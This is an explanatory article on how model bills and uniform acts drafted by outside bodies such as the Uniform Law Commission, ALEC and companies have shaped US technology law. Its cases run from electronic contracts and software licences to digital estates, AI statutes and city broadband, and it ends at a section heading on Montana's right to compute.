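# How model legislation drafted outside government has shaped technology law

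## What model legislation is and how an outside draft becomes law

In 2021 Virginia enacted a consumer privacy law that Amazon had drafted. Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* reports that the company increased its political donations in the state tenfold over five years before lawmakers passed the bill. Amazon persuaded a Democratic state legislator to introduce it, according to Wyrich's *Lawmakers push for federal data privacy law*. Outside drafting is lawful and common in the United States, and many of the country's technology laws began this way, including the rules on electronic contracts and the recent statutes on advanced AI.

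A *model bill* (or model legislation) is a text that people outside a legislature write for legislators to introduce, often in several states. Journalists sometimes call it a copycat bill. A *uniform act* is a model bill that the Uniform Law Commission (ULC), a body of state-appointed lawyers, has approved for every state to adopt in the same words. The ULC also issues what it calls model acts, for subjects where a law can achieve its main purposes even if some states adopt only parts of it. A *template* is any text that later bills copy, whether a model bill or a law already in force. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) found that chatbot safety bills in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington largely followed SB 243, a 2025 California law.

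Californians use "author" and "sponsor" differently from most other Americans. In California, a bill's *author* is the legislator who introduces and carries it, even if that legislator wrote none of it. The *sponsor* is an outside group that proposes the bill, often helps write it, and campaigns for it. In Congress and most other states, "sponsor" means the legislator. Even in Sacramento, the term is loosely defined. KQED's *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself* reported that legislative aides, asked in 2015 what made a group a sponsor, each gave a different answer. State senator Jerry Hill had hosted a private meeting on aircraft taxes, and two attendees said the airlines had drafted bill language for it. He did not label the resulting bill as sponsored because, in his view, a sponsor controls which amendments go in, and he made those decisions himself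 on his bills.

### Who writes the drafts

State legislators want outside drafts partly because many legislatures meet part-time and have few staff. Michael Squires, an editor who had investigated copied bills for *The Arizona Republic*, described these limits in the National Press Foundation's *How to Report on “Copycat Legislation,” from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* (2022). A ready-made bill also gives legislators something to show voters at the next election and can help them gain access to donors.

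The most formal supplier of model legislation is the Uniform Law Commission (ULC), which dates from 1892. Its more than 300 commissioners are practising lawyers, judges, law professors and some legislators, all unpaid, and most of its money comes from state appropriations. Anyone may suggest a subject. If the commission takes it up, a reporter, usually a law professor, drafts the act with a small committee of commissioners. Committee meetings are open to the public, and the commission invites interested groups to send observers, who may join the discussion (Uniform Law Commission, *Types of Committees*). The commission posts the drafts online, and the full body goes through each act section by section at no fewer than two annual meetings. Each state then has one vote, and an act needs the approval of a majority of the states present and at least twenty states in all. The ULC "can only propose"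 legislation, however (Uniform Law Commission, *About Us*). A legislature that takes up a uniform act gets a text that specialists have worked on for at least two years and that is meant to match other states' laws. It is less likely to get help with a politically controversial issue. The Wisconsin Policy Project (2021), a series from that state's legislative research bureau, notes that the ULC generally tries to avoid such subjects.

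The American Law Institute, a private society of judges, lawyers and scholars, is similarly cautious. Its best-known works, the Restatements, set out judge-made law for courts, but it also writes model codes in statutory language for legislatures (American Law Institute, 2025). With the ULC, it produced the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has enacted in whole or in part. The institute's governing Council and its membership must both approve a text. According to The ALI Adviser, the institute's blog, the institute has avoided "novel social legislation" and has preferred to build on earlier statutes. Few such statutes exist for a new technology, so groups with a stake in the result do much of the drafting.

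The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) puts legislators and companies in the same organisation. According to ALEC's *American Legislative Exchange Council Transparency and Public Engagement* (2013, updated October 2026), nearly one-third of all state legislators belong. Business leaders and private groups help develop its model policies in eleven task forces, but only elected officials may introduce a proposal, and only a board of elected officials may approve it. These rules restrict who may propose a text, but not who may write it. ALEC publishes the approved texts, which lapse after ten years unless members renew them. ALEC's practical advantage is that the legislators who debated a model bill can introduce it in their own states.

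Advocacy groups usually have to find legislators to introduce their bills one at a time. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* describes a model bill that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wrote with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay. It treats chatbots as products and makes their makers responsible for the harm they cause. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reported that lawmakers in Arizona and Vermont had introduced versions of it. Such groups can also offer a legislator allies. Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill* reports more than 70 endorsing organisations.

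Companies know their own products better than any legislator does, know which clauses would hurt them, and can pay for lobbyists, lawyers and pollsters. In some of the chatbot laws that states enacted in 2026 after heavy input from industry, NPR found exemptions, or *carve-outs*, that cover most of the popular chatbots. A trade association, which represents many companies, can also supply a template without drafting anything. Wham (2026), in *Nebraska's LB 525 As A Model for AI Chatbot Legislation*, recommended an enacted Nebraska law to other states on a website of the Computer & Communications Industry Association.

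In some states, an outside draft can become law without going through the legislature. In California, anyone may write a ballot initiative, submit it to the attorney general for a title and summary, and collect signatures; if enough are valid, it goes to a statewide vote, as California Globe describes. Legislative committees don't amend the text, and voters can only accept or reject it. Some initiatives can also be hard to change after they pass, because amendments need a two-thirds vote in both houses.

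### From draft to law

Every other outside draft has to go through a legislature. California's procedure is especially well documented, and most states follow the same broad sequence.

A draft written outside government needs a legislator to introduce it. In California only 120 people can do this, as Capitol Weekly's *The life cycle of a bill in the California Legislature* points out, and each may introduce only a limited number of bills. In Capitol Weekly's *High noon for unbacked bills*, published when Arnold Schwarzenegger was governor, the lobbyist Randy Perry said he tried the chair of the key committee first, then its members, then other sympathetic legislators, and telephoned his friends in the last days before the deadline. An animal-rights campaigner in the same article bought an advertisement ("Wanted: An author with heart") and found two legislators an hour before the deadline.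 At this stage, which the public does not see, the outside group controls the wording, though a legislator can ask for changes as a condition of carrying the bill.

The draft then goes to the Office of Legislative Counsel, the legislature's lawyers, who review and finalise it even when outsiders have supplied a complete text. They are responsible for its legal form and "don't have an opinion on your policy goals", the lobbyist Micheli (2026) writes in *Suggestions to Legislators, Staff, and Lobbyists on Bill and Amendment Drafting*. Capitol Weekly's *Using model or uniform acts for bill drafting* advises drafters to adjust a uniform act's numbering, headings and definitions to state style and otherwise leave the language alone. The group behind the idea may check the result before introduction, according to the California State Assembly's website.

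Lobbyists can also get this drafting help before a legislator has agreed to author the bill, by asking through a friendly legislator's office. People in the Capitol call the resulting draft an unbacked bill, because it lacks the coloured sheet that lists a bill's authors. KQED's *Details Hidden on Legislative Lawyers Drafting Bills for Influential Groups* brought the practice to wider notice in 2015. Small groups without lawyers benefit from it, but well-prepared lobbyists use it to keep several versions of a proposal in reserve. Outsiders cannot see how often this happens, because Legislative Counsel treats all its work as protected by lawyer-client confidentiality. It would not tell KQED even the total number of unbacked bills.

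Introducing a bill makes its text public. The bill receives a number and a first reading, and the legislature normally waits 30 days before acting on it. The published text may still be nearly empty. Of the 2,576 bills that California legislators introduced by the 2019 deadline, 694 were placeholders that stated an intention and promised details later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers and lobbyists hustle to write hundreds of bills* (2019). The bill also does not name its sponsor. Committee staff may name the sponsor in their analyses, but in 2015 they relied on what bill authors chose to tell them.

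Most of the visible bargaining takes place in committee. A policy committee hears the bill, and a fiscal committee hears it too if it would cost the state money. Sponsors often lead the testimony, opponents respond, and the members may pass, amend or defeat the bill. The author formally handles the amendments, but how much say the sponsor has over which ones are acceptable varies from bill to bill. The public can attend the hearings and read each amended version and the staff analyses, but usually cannot follow the negotiations behind an amendment. A bill's supporters may change during this stage. California's chatbot bill SB 243, for example, narrowed considerably from its first version and lost some of its support, Governing reported.

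Most bills need a simple majority in each house, 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly. Members can still amend the text on the floor, and the second house repeats the process. If the second house changes the bill, the first must agree to the changes or send the dispute to a conference committee of three members from each house. The Assembly warns citizens that conference meetings come at short notice late in the session and are easy to miss.

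The governor then has 12 days, or 30 for the many bills that arrive at the end of a session, to sign the bill, veto it or let it become law unsigned. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but the California Budget & Policy Center calls overrides "extremely rare". The governor therefore has great influence over a bill's wording, despite having no formal power to edit it.

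New York has turned that influence into a regular procedure. The governor may sign a bill on condition that the legislature later amends it through a second bill, called a chapter amendment. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a guide from a group that campaigns for open government, explains that the governor's office negotiates the terms with legislative leaders and the bill's authors behind closed doors. As far as the group knows, the deal is only a handshake agreement. The public sees the exact wording when the second bill appears, which may be weeks after the signing ceremony. The original text is law until the second bill passes. This gives lobbyists who lost in committee another chance to change the law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which regulates developers of the most capable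 AI models, in December 2025. The amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 substantially overhauled it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

### Enforcement and preemption

Drafters often fight hardest over who may enforce a law and which other laws it displaces. A *private right of action* lets an injured person sue under the law. The usual alternative is to let only the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, enforce it. Consumer advocates tend to want private suits because an attorney general's office has limited staff and many other duties, and may decline a case for political reasons. Companies answer that private suits, above all class actions, reward lawyers for pursuing technical violations and make the cost of a mistake impossible to predict. A single sentence can settle the choice. The ULC's 2021 privacy act gave enforcement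 to attorneys general and stated that "a private cause of action is not authorized", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Uniform Law Commission Finalizes Model State Privacy Law*. Most of the chatbot proposals in Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) also rely on attorneys general, though a significant minority would add private suits.

The maximum penalty matters more when only the attorney general can enforce the law. The RAISE amendment cut the maximum for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

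*Preemption* is the displacement of state or local law by the law of a higher level of government. A federal statute can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which cancels anything stricter. It can also bar state rules on matters it does not regulate. A company facing fifty legislatures may therefore prefer one preemptive federal law to any number of favourable state bills, while advocates who have won in the states may prefer no federal law to a weak one. Preemption is currently disputed in AI policy. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. How much state law this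 clause would remove depends on how courts read "targeting" and "development". In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws.

### How a draft can matter

The ULC asks legislatures for *verbatim adoption*, the easiest kind of influence to recognise. Researchers look for it by measuring text reuse, the overlap of wording between bills. Overlap is good evidence that bills share a source, but much weaker evidence of who that source was. The National Press Foundation points out that most opioid bills share a standard definition of opioids, even though no one copied a whole bill. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found similarly worded carve-outs in several states' chatbot bills. The resemblance suggested coordination, but Google did not respond to questions about whether it had shaped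 them.

In *adoption after amendment*, legislators keep most of a draft but change some of its provisions. Even small changes in wording can matter, as New York's RAISE Act shows. According to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Hochul's opening offer was almost word for word California's SB 53, which had itself changed significantly at the urging of AI developers. Legislators accepted most of that text but gave companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, instead of the 15 days California allowed.

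A failed draft can shape a later law, sometimes in another state. The digital rights group EFF traced Virginia's privacy bill, which Amazon wrote, to a bill that technology companies had backed in Washington State, where it had been under debate for two years without passing.

Finally, a company may offer *a draft to head off a stricter one*. In March 2025, days after Utah passed a law requiring app stores to verify users' ages, Google, which runs one of the largest app stores, published its own proposal. Google accused Meta and other companies of promoting such bills to shift their responsibilities onto app stores, according to LexisNexis' *Google's Response to App Store Age-Verification Legislation* (2025). Such a draft can succeed without becoming law if it gives hesitant legislators a reason to drop the bill it was meant to replace.

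## Uniform acts on electronic contracts, software and digital accounts

Between 1999 and 2015, the Uniform Law Commission (ULC) wrote uniform acts on electronic contracts, software licences and the online accounts of people who have died. Forty-nine states enacted the act on contracts. Two enacted the one on software, and several others passed laws to shield their residents from it. Almost no state enacted the act on online accounts until the commission rewrote it on terms that Google and Facebook could accept. The drafting procedure was much the same each time, so the different outcomes had more to do with who stood to lose from each act and how much influence they had over state legislatures.

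### How the commission makes a uniform act

A proposal goes first to the Uniform Law Commission's (ULC) Committee on Scope and Program. Past proposals have come from bar associations, state agencies, private interest groups and individuals, according to LegiSource's *The Uniform Law Process Takes its Time* (2015). Before drafting begins, the committee may pass the idea to a study committee, which recommends whether to go ahead. Study committees sometimes meet interested groups to gauge the need for a law, its likely scope and how much support it would have, according to the ULC's *Study Committees*.

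If the project survives, a drafting committee takes over. The American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation, assigns an advisor to each committee, and its specialist sections often send more. Observers from companies, trade associations and consumer groups can argue for changes, but only commissioners vote. According to the Uniform Law Commission's *Drafting Committees*, a committee typically holds two drafting meetings a year besides the debate at the annual meeting. A trade association can easily pay someone to attend them all, but a small consumer group may not be able to. Scholars who study the ULC as a "private legislature" have long worried about that imbalance.

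After the second reading and the vote by states, the commissioners return to their states and look for legislators to introduce the act. Some have unusually good access to legislators because the constitution of the Uniform Law Commission makes the head of each state's bill-drafting office a commissioner, or lets that person name an alternate. Bion Gregory of California's Office of Legislative Counsel, for example, sat on the committee that wrote the electronic transactions act.

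Groups that lost an argument in the drafting committee can raise it again in the legislature. *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026), published by Stradley Ronon, the law firm of ULC president Lisa Jacobs, gives examples from Pennsylvania. Community Legal Services of Philadelphia has raised concerns about a uniform act on consumer debt judgments, and the firm expects the act to pass there only with changes that satisfy the group. A police union and some district attorneys are challenging another act, which would require police to record interrogations.

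### Electronic contracts

In the late 1990s many state laws still assumed that business happened on paper. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), published by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (the ULC's older name), cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston count of more than 2,500 state laws that required people to keep their cancelled cheques. A bank could not move fully to electronic processing while its customers had to store the paper. Utah's mid-1990s law on electronic contracting favoured one technology, signatures made with cryptographic keys, but the commissioners wanted a rule that would work for any technology.

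Under section 7 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), no one may deny a record or signature legal effect "solely because it is in electronic form", in the wording that PocketLaw's *Legal recognition of electronic records, electronic signatures and electronic contracts* reproduces from Mississippi's version. The same protection covers a contract formed with an electronic record. Where another law requires a writing or a signature, an electronic one will do. The word "solely" means that a court can still refuse to enforce an emailed contract if one side lied or never agreed to it, just as it could with a paper contract.

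UETA leaves nearly everything else to existing law. It applies only to parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though a court may infer that agreement from their conduct. It doesn't settle who made a disputed signature or what the signature commits that person to. An electronic signature can be a sound, a symbol or a process, such as a click, if the person meant to sign.

The central idea came from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which writes model laws for national governments. UNCITRAL describes a model law as a "suggested pattern" for lawmakers to consider. Its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce had already provided that information could not be denied legal effect solely because it took the form of a "data message", and UETA's drafters listed it first among their sources. But they dropped the Model Law's requirement that the method used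 for an electronic signature be reliable enough for its purpose. UETA requires intent instead, which makes an agreement made with a casual click easier to enforce. Two drafting bodies with no power to make law had worked on the text before state legislators saw it.

Congress gave states an unusual incentive to adopt UETA verbatim, which the ULC can only request. In June 2000 it passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN), which applies the same basic rule as UETA to interstate and foreign commerce and overrides state laws that require paper. Its supporters promoted it as a temporary measure until the states could consider UETA. A state can replace E-SIGN's main rule with its own law if it enacts UETA in the form the commissioners approved in 1999, or if it adopts other procedures that are consistent with E-SIGN and don't favour a particular technology. A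 legislature that added its own exceptions to UETA risked federal preemption of those exceptions.

Most states enacted UETA quickly. The title of the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 3699*, from the 1999–2000 session, described the bill as enacting the commissioners' act. California was the first state to enact UETA, according to the American Corporate Counsel Association (2001), but it was also the most notable state to alter it. DLA Piper (2021) warns that California's version exempts many more transactions, for which electronic records count only if another California law expressly allows them. Illinois became the 49th state to enact UETA in June 2021, when it repealed its own electronic commerce law and, as InsureReinsure notes, ended E-SIGN's preemption of that older law.

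New York is still the only state that has not adopted the act. The Future of Privacy Forum's more recent *From Chatbot to Checkout* also counts 49 states, and Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* adds the District of Columbia. New York's absence makes little practical difference because its own statute gives an electronic signature the same validity as a handwritten one, and its courts read that statute as consistent with E-SIGN. The wording varies more among states than the count suggests, but the basic rule now applies throughout the country.

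UETA also covers contracts made by automated systems. It defines an *electronic agent* as a program or other automated means used to start an action or respond to one without a person's review. Under section 14, two such agents can form a contract even if nobody knew what the agents were doing or saw the resulting terms. The drafters had in mind a carmaker's computer that orders parts from a supplier's computer. In their official comment, they treated the program as a tool, so the person who uses it is generally responsible for the results. They also thought that artificial intelligence might, within the useful life of the act, let agents "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts to adapt the definition if it did.

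Lawyers now apply the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) to AI systems that shop for people. The Future of Privacy Forum reads it as suggesting that such purchases can be valid. UETA also lets a person undo their own mistake in dealing with another party's machine if the machine gave them no chance to correct it and they act promptly, but that rule was not written for a buyer whose own AI agent orders the wrong thing. UNCITRAL has since written another model law, on automated contracting, which covers AI and offers governments a rule for cases in which an automated system does something its user could not reasonably have expected.

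### Software licences

UETA required almost nobody to give anything up. The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), which the commissioners approved at the same July 1999 meeting in Denver, would have settled a dispute between software companies and their customers.

UCITA began as part of a plan to update the Uniform Commercial Code, whose Article 2 covers sales of goods. Software companies usually license their products instead of selling them, so the drafters proposed a separate Article 2B for licences. A new article needs the approval of both the ULC and the American Law Institute. In May 1998 the institute's members passed a motion criticising the draft's treatment of assent to standard-form terms and calling for more work on it. The following April the two bodies announced that the text would not become part of the code. The ULC renamed it UCITA and went ahead alone.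 The act therefore lacked the institute's endorsement and a place in a code that legislatures were used to enacting. LawSites (2003), a guide to legal websites, later cited the fight over Article 2B as its example of how controversial the commissioners' work could be.

The argument was mainly about terms that customers could not see before they paid. A person might buy a boxed program in a shop and first see the licence during installation. UCITA made such a licence binding if the customer clicked to accept it, provided that anyone who refused could return the program for a refund. It also gave vendors wide freedom to choose which state's law would govern the licence. Under the 1999 text, a vendor could use "electronic self-help", which meant shutting down a customer's software remotely, in some disputes if the licence allowed it and the vendor gave notice first.

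Supporters, among them Microsoft and AOL, had a reasonable case. Software costs little to copy, and a vendor that can enforce limits on use can charge a student less than a bank. A federal appeals court had already enforced a licence inside a software box in 1996, in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*. National sellers also wanted one set of rules. Critics answered that uniformity was a poor reason to adopt rules that favoured sellers. Librarians feared that licences would take away uses that copyright law allows, such as lending. Many state attorneys general objected on behalf of consumers. Insurance companies, which depended on other firms' software, did not want suppliers to be able to switch off their systems. The insurers' opposition probably mattered a great deal, because they already had lobbyists in every state capital and could not be dismissed as hostile to business.

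Virginia, where AOL had its headquarters, enacted UCITA in March 2000, and Maryland followed within weeks with some added protection for consumers. No other state enacted it, but it could still affect customers everywhere, because a vendor in any state could write into its licence that Virginia law applied. Iowa responded in 2000 with what lawyers called a "bomb shelter" law, which let its residents escape such clauses. North Carolina, West Virginia and Vermont later passed similar laws.

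In 2002 the ULC tried to save the act with amendments that banned electronic self-help, allowed customers to take programs apart to make them work with other software, and stopped vendors from forbidding public criticism of mass-market products. Nearly all the amendments favoured customers, but they came after the opposition had organised. Early in 2003 the ULC withdrew its request for the ABA's endorsement, and in August it stopped promoting the act. Software companies lost less than the act's failure suggests, because courts in other states went on enforcing many click-through licences under ordinary contract law.

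### The online accounts of the dead

When Justin Ellsworth, an American marine, died in Iraq in 2004, his father asked Yahoo for his son's emails. Yahoo refused, citing its terms of service, until a Michigan probate court ordered it in 2005 to hand them over. Executors had the same problem with photographs, bills and bank statements that existed only online. In an annual report from about 2012, the Uniform Law Commission listed access to digital assets among the projects it had to address, even though they might be "new" for it.

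The federal Stored Communications Act of 1986 made the problem harder. It generally bars email and similar services from disclosing the contents of messages without the lawful consent of the sender or a recipient. The act does not say plainly whether an executor can give that consent for someone who has died, so a company that guessed wrong could face a lawsuit.

The Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, which the ULC approved in 2014, favoured the executor. A *fiduciary* is someone with a legal duty to manage another person's affairs, such as an executor, a trustee or a guardian. Under the act, an executor could act in the dead person's place and counted as having that person's consent under the federal statute. The act also voided terms of service that blocked a fiduciary's access, unless the user had agreed to the restriction separately from the other terms. Google, Facebook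 and other companies had taken part as observers but did not get the rule they wanted. Delaware passed a law based on the draft in the summer of 2014. Legislators introduced the act in more than twenty states the next year, but none of those bills became law.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members included Google, Facebook and Yahoo, fought the ULC's text with its own model bill, the Privacy Expectation Afterlife and Choices Act (PEAC Act). The bill was based on the assumption that people want their messages to stay private after death. Under it, an executor needed a court order even for basic account records and could read messages only if the user had consented in a will or through an account setting. Civil liberties groups also opposed the ULC's text, so legislators had a reason to hesitate that did not come from the companies. Virginia enacted a version of the PEAC Act in 2015.

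The commissioners then negotiated with the companies and, in July 2015, approved a revised uniform act that changed the disputed clauses.

| Clause | ULC act, 2014 | PEAC Act | ULC revised act, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor's access to the contents of messages | Yes, unless the will or a court forbids it | Only if the user consented, and with a court order | Only if the user consented |
| Access to a log of who wrote to whom and when | Yes, by default | With a court order | Yes, unless the user refused |
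| Terms of service that block access | Void unless the user agreed to them separately | Remain in force | Apply if the user left no other instructions |
| Court order | Not normally needed | Always needed | The company may insist on one |

The most important change was to the first clause, because most people leave no instructions about their email and the default therefore decides most cases. The revised act also ranks a user's instructions. A user's choice in a company's own online tool, such as Google's Inactive Account Manager, overrides the will if the user could change that choice at any time. The will and similar documents rank next, followed by the terms of service. Companies may charge a reasonable fee, decide whether to give the executor full access, partial access or a copy of the data, and refuse to recover material that the user deleted.

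The ULC kept some of what it had wanted. Executors can see the log without a court order unless the company asks for one, and they can usually obtain digital property other than private messages. The act also covers trustees, guardians and people acting under a power of attorney, whereas the PEAC Act dealt only with the dead. Some of the concessions also served people who would rather keep their messages from their families. Still, the companies got the rule they most wanted, along with protection from liability when they comply in good faith.

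The revised act spread quickly once the companies stopped opposing it. More than forty states have adopted it, some with changes. Virginia replaced its version of the PEAC Act with the revised act in 2017. Few states enacted NetChoice's model bill, but its main rule is now law in most of the country because the ULC included it in the revised uniform act.

### Drafting on AI in 2026

The Uniform Law Commission (ULC) has not approved a uniform act on AI. In September 2023 it set up a study committee on the use of AI by state governments. The committee's assignment, as reproduced by CDIA, a trade association for credit bureaus and other data companies, covers audits, bias, appeals against decisions, and how agencies buy AI tools. The ULC's *Survey of the Legal Landscape on the Government Use of AI* (2024) sorted existing laws and proposals into procurement rules, procedural safeguards and laws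 for particular settings. By April 2026 the project was still at the study stage. An act limited to government use of AI would also leave the companies that train the models largely alone.

Other ULC projects touch on AI indirectly. Study committees are looking at data from the brain and nervous system, protection of a person's name, image and likeness, and children's safety online. A drafting committee on pornographic deepfakes of real people was inactive in May 2026. The Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) announced seven new committees, including ones on deed fraud, pet custody and subscription charges for cars, but none was mainly about AI. The four acts the commissioners approved in July 2026 concerned trusts and estates, Native American child welfare, occupational licences for military families, and property held for children.

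This is partly because uniform acts are slow to draft, and the states then have to enact them. The ULC is probably also cautious. Although it did attempt a general privacy act in 2021, UCITA and the first act on online accounts had already shown how easily a large industry, or an industry's customers, could stop an act in the legislatures.

In October 2024 the American Law Institute's Council approved *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project on who should pay when an AI system causes harm. Mark Geistfeld of New York University leads it, and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale has since joined as a second reporter. In the institute's *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Geistfeld explained that there were too few court decisions on AI to restate. Principles can instead recommend what the law should be. The institute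 addresses them mainly to legislatures, agencies and private organisations, but also to courts when the law on a subject is new, so a judge could adopt a recommendation that no legislature has voted on.

The project covers bodily injury and property damage, but not copyright, defamation or privacy. The law firm Ballard Spahr summarized an interview with Geistfeld in *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026). The open questions in that summary include whether an AI system is a product or a service, and how to divide responsibility among the company that trains a model, the business that builds it into something else and the person who uses it.

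The choice between negligence and strict liability could matter most to AI companies. Under negligence, an injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which is hard when even the developer can't fully explain the system's output. Strict liability removes that burden. Articles featured in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* disagree about which should prevail. One defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis for holding developers of general-purpose models liable. Another argues that the usual case for strict liability overlooks how much such liability would add to the cost of compensating victims through insurance. A third proposes reviving an older form of strict product liability, based on what consumers expect.

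The American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists participants from some of the companies with the most at stake (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind). It also lists judges, law professors, lawyers who represent injured people, and staff of the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the trade union federation AFL-CIO. Two of the participants took part in the 1999 debates. Stephen Chow served on the UETA drafting committee, and Cem Kaner, a software engineer and lawyer, campaigned against UCITA. The list doesn't show who has influenced the text, which the two reporters draft.

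In February 2026 the leaders of the U.S. Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Intellectual Property (2026) wrote to the institute that more than a third of the participants in its Restatement of copyright law had resigned in May 2025, just before the final vote, and had asked the institute to remove their names from the work. If participants in the AI liability project resigned in similar numbers, judges and legislators would have less reason to treat the Principles as the settled view of the profession.

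The American Law Institute's AI project is still at an early stage. The *ALI Reporter* (2026) lists it as ongoing, and members voted on drafts from seven other projects at their annual meeting in May. The institute scheduled a meeting on 30 October 2026 for advisers and interested members to discuss a Preliminary Draft. Only participants and the Council may see drafts at that stage, according to a note in the institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The companies' representatives on the project can therefore comment on the wording well before the public can read it, since the institute releases later Discussion Drafts and Tentative Drafts only after an annual meeting.

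## The American Legislative Exchange Council on city broadband and the right to compute

Companies on the American Law Institute's AI project can comment on its drafts, while companies that join the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) can also vote on its model bills. In 2002 ALEC adopted a model act restricting city-owned broadband. It now promotes a "right to compute" model act, which makes it harder for governments to restrict computers, software and AI. Both acts limit governments, and they have affected cities and counties most.

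### How ALEC adopts a model bill

Only a legislator may introduce a proposal in an ALEC task force, but an outside group can write it. *Taxing Bias* (2025), by the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, reports that "public and private sector ALEC members" voted that July to adopt a model bill on AI taxes that the advocacy group had drafted. Traditionally, legislators and private members voted separately and a proposal needed a majority of each group, so the private members could stop it from reaching ALEC's board even if most of the legislators wanted it.

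For decades ALEC generally shared its model bills only with its members, until the Center for Media and Democracy, a watchdog group, released more than 800 leaked texts in July 2011. North Carolina had enacted a bill restricting city broadband two months earlier, so few people outside ALEC could have compared it with ALEC's model during the debate.

### City-owned broadband

Around 2000, cities with slow or expensive internet service began building their own networks, often through an electric utility they already owned. Cable and telephone companies complained that they were competing with governments that could tax, borrow cheaply and control access to the streets.

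ALEC's model bill on city broadband was the Municipal Telecommunications Private Industry Safeguards Act. Under it, a city that wanted to sell cable, telephone or internet service first had to hold public hearings, commission a feasibility study and win a local vote. The city could not subsidise the service from taxes or from its other utilities, and its prices had to reflect costs that a private company would pay, such as taxes, even if the city did not pay them. Each rule can be defended as a protection for taxpayers, but together they give an established company time to respond, a detailed account of the city's plans, and a referendum campaign in which it can outspend the city.

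AT&T, Comcast and Time Warner Cable belonged to ALEC during the years when states were passing such laws. Membership gave them a say in ALEC's policies, but it doesn't show who wrote this one. Texas and Missouri had already restricted city networks in the 1990s, and Utah passed a law in 2001 with a similar sequence of hearings and studies, so the idea did not begin with ALEC. In 2004 the Supreme Court held in *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* that federal telecommunications law did not prevent states from barring their own cities from offering telecommunications service.

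North Carolina's law grew out of a dispute over Wilson, a city in the east of the state. Wilson could not persuade the existing companies to build the network it wanted, so it built its own and opened the service, Greenlight, in 2008. Time Warner Cable, the local cable company, lobbied for restrictions in several legislative sessions without success. Republicans then won both houses in the 2010 election, and Representative Marilyn Avila introduced House Bill 129. Governor Beverly Perdue, a Democrat, let it become law without her signature in May 2011.

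Under that law, a city can sell broadband only within its own boundaries. Before it builds, it has to hold hearings and invite private companies to propose a partnership, and it needs voters' approval to borrow. It may not price the service below cost, including the taxes and financing costs a private company would face. Existing city networks were exempt from most of these rules as long as they stayed inside fixed areas. Wilson's area was its home county, so its network, Greenlight, survived but could not expand to neighbouring towns that wanted it.

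The North Carolina law and ALEC's model have the same main provisions but different wording. Both require hearings and a public vote, ban subsidies, and make the city count costs it does not pay. These similarities are weak evidence of copying, because earlier state laws contained the same provisions and Time Warner Cable was lobbying for them directly. ALEC may have helped spread the idea among legislators without supplying the text.

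Wilson and the electric utility of Chattanooga, Tennessee, asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to override their states' limits on where they could offer service. In February 2015 the FCC agreed by three votes to two, relying on a 1996 statute that directs it to remove barriers to broadband investment. A federal appeals court reversed the decision in August 2016. The court reasoned that a state's power over its own cities is so basic that the FCC needed clear authorisation from Congress to interfere with it, which the statute did not provide. Wilson had meanwhile extended Greenlight to the small town of Pinetops, which kept the service only because the legislature passed a special exception in 2017.

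Counts of these laws vary because some states ban city networks outright while others only add paperwork. BroadbandNow, a website that compares internet providers, counted 26 states with restrictions in 2019, the highest figure in its series. By 2024 the usual count was 16. Arkansas and Washington removed most of their limits in 2021, after the pandemic made poor home connections much harder to defend. Colorado repealed its law in 2023. That law had required a local vote before a city could offer service, and more than a hundred communities had voted to opt out. Minnesota repealed its law in 2024.

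City networks have a mixed record, and both sides can cite examples from it. Chattanooga's utility offered gigabit service across its territory in 2010, years before most private companies offered it anywhere. Provo, Utah, sold its struggling network to Google for one dollar in 2013 and kept paying off the debt. A rule requiring a city to study the costs first might have helped Provo. A boundary that stopped Wilson from serving Pinetops is harder to justify, since Pinetops wanted the service.

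### Montana's right to compute

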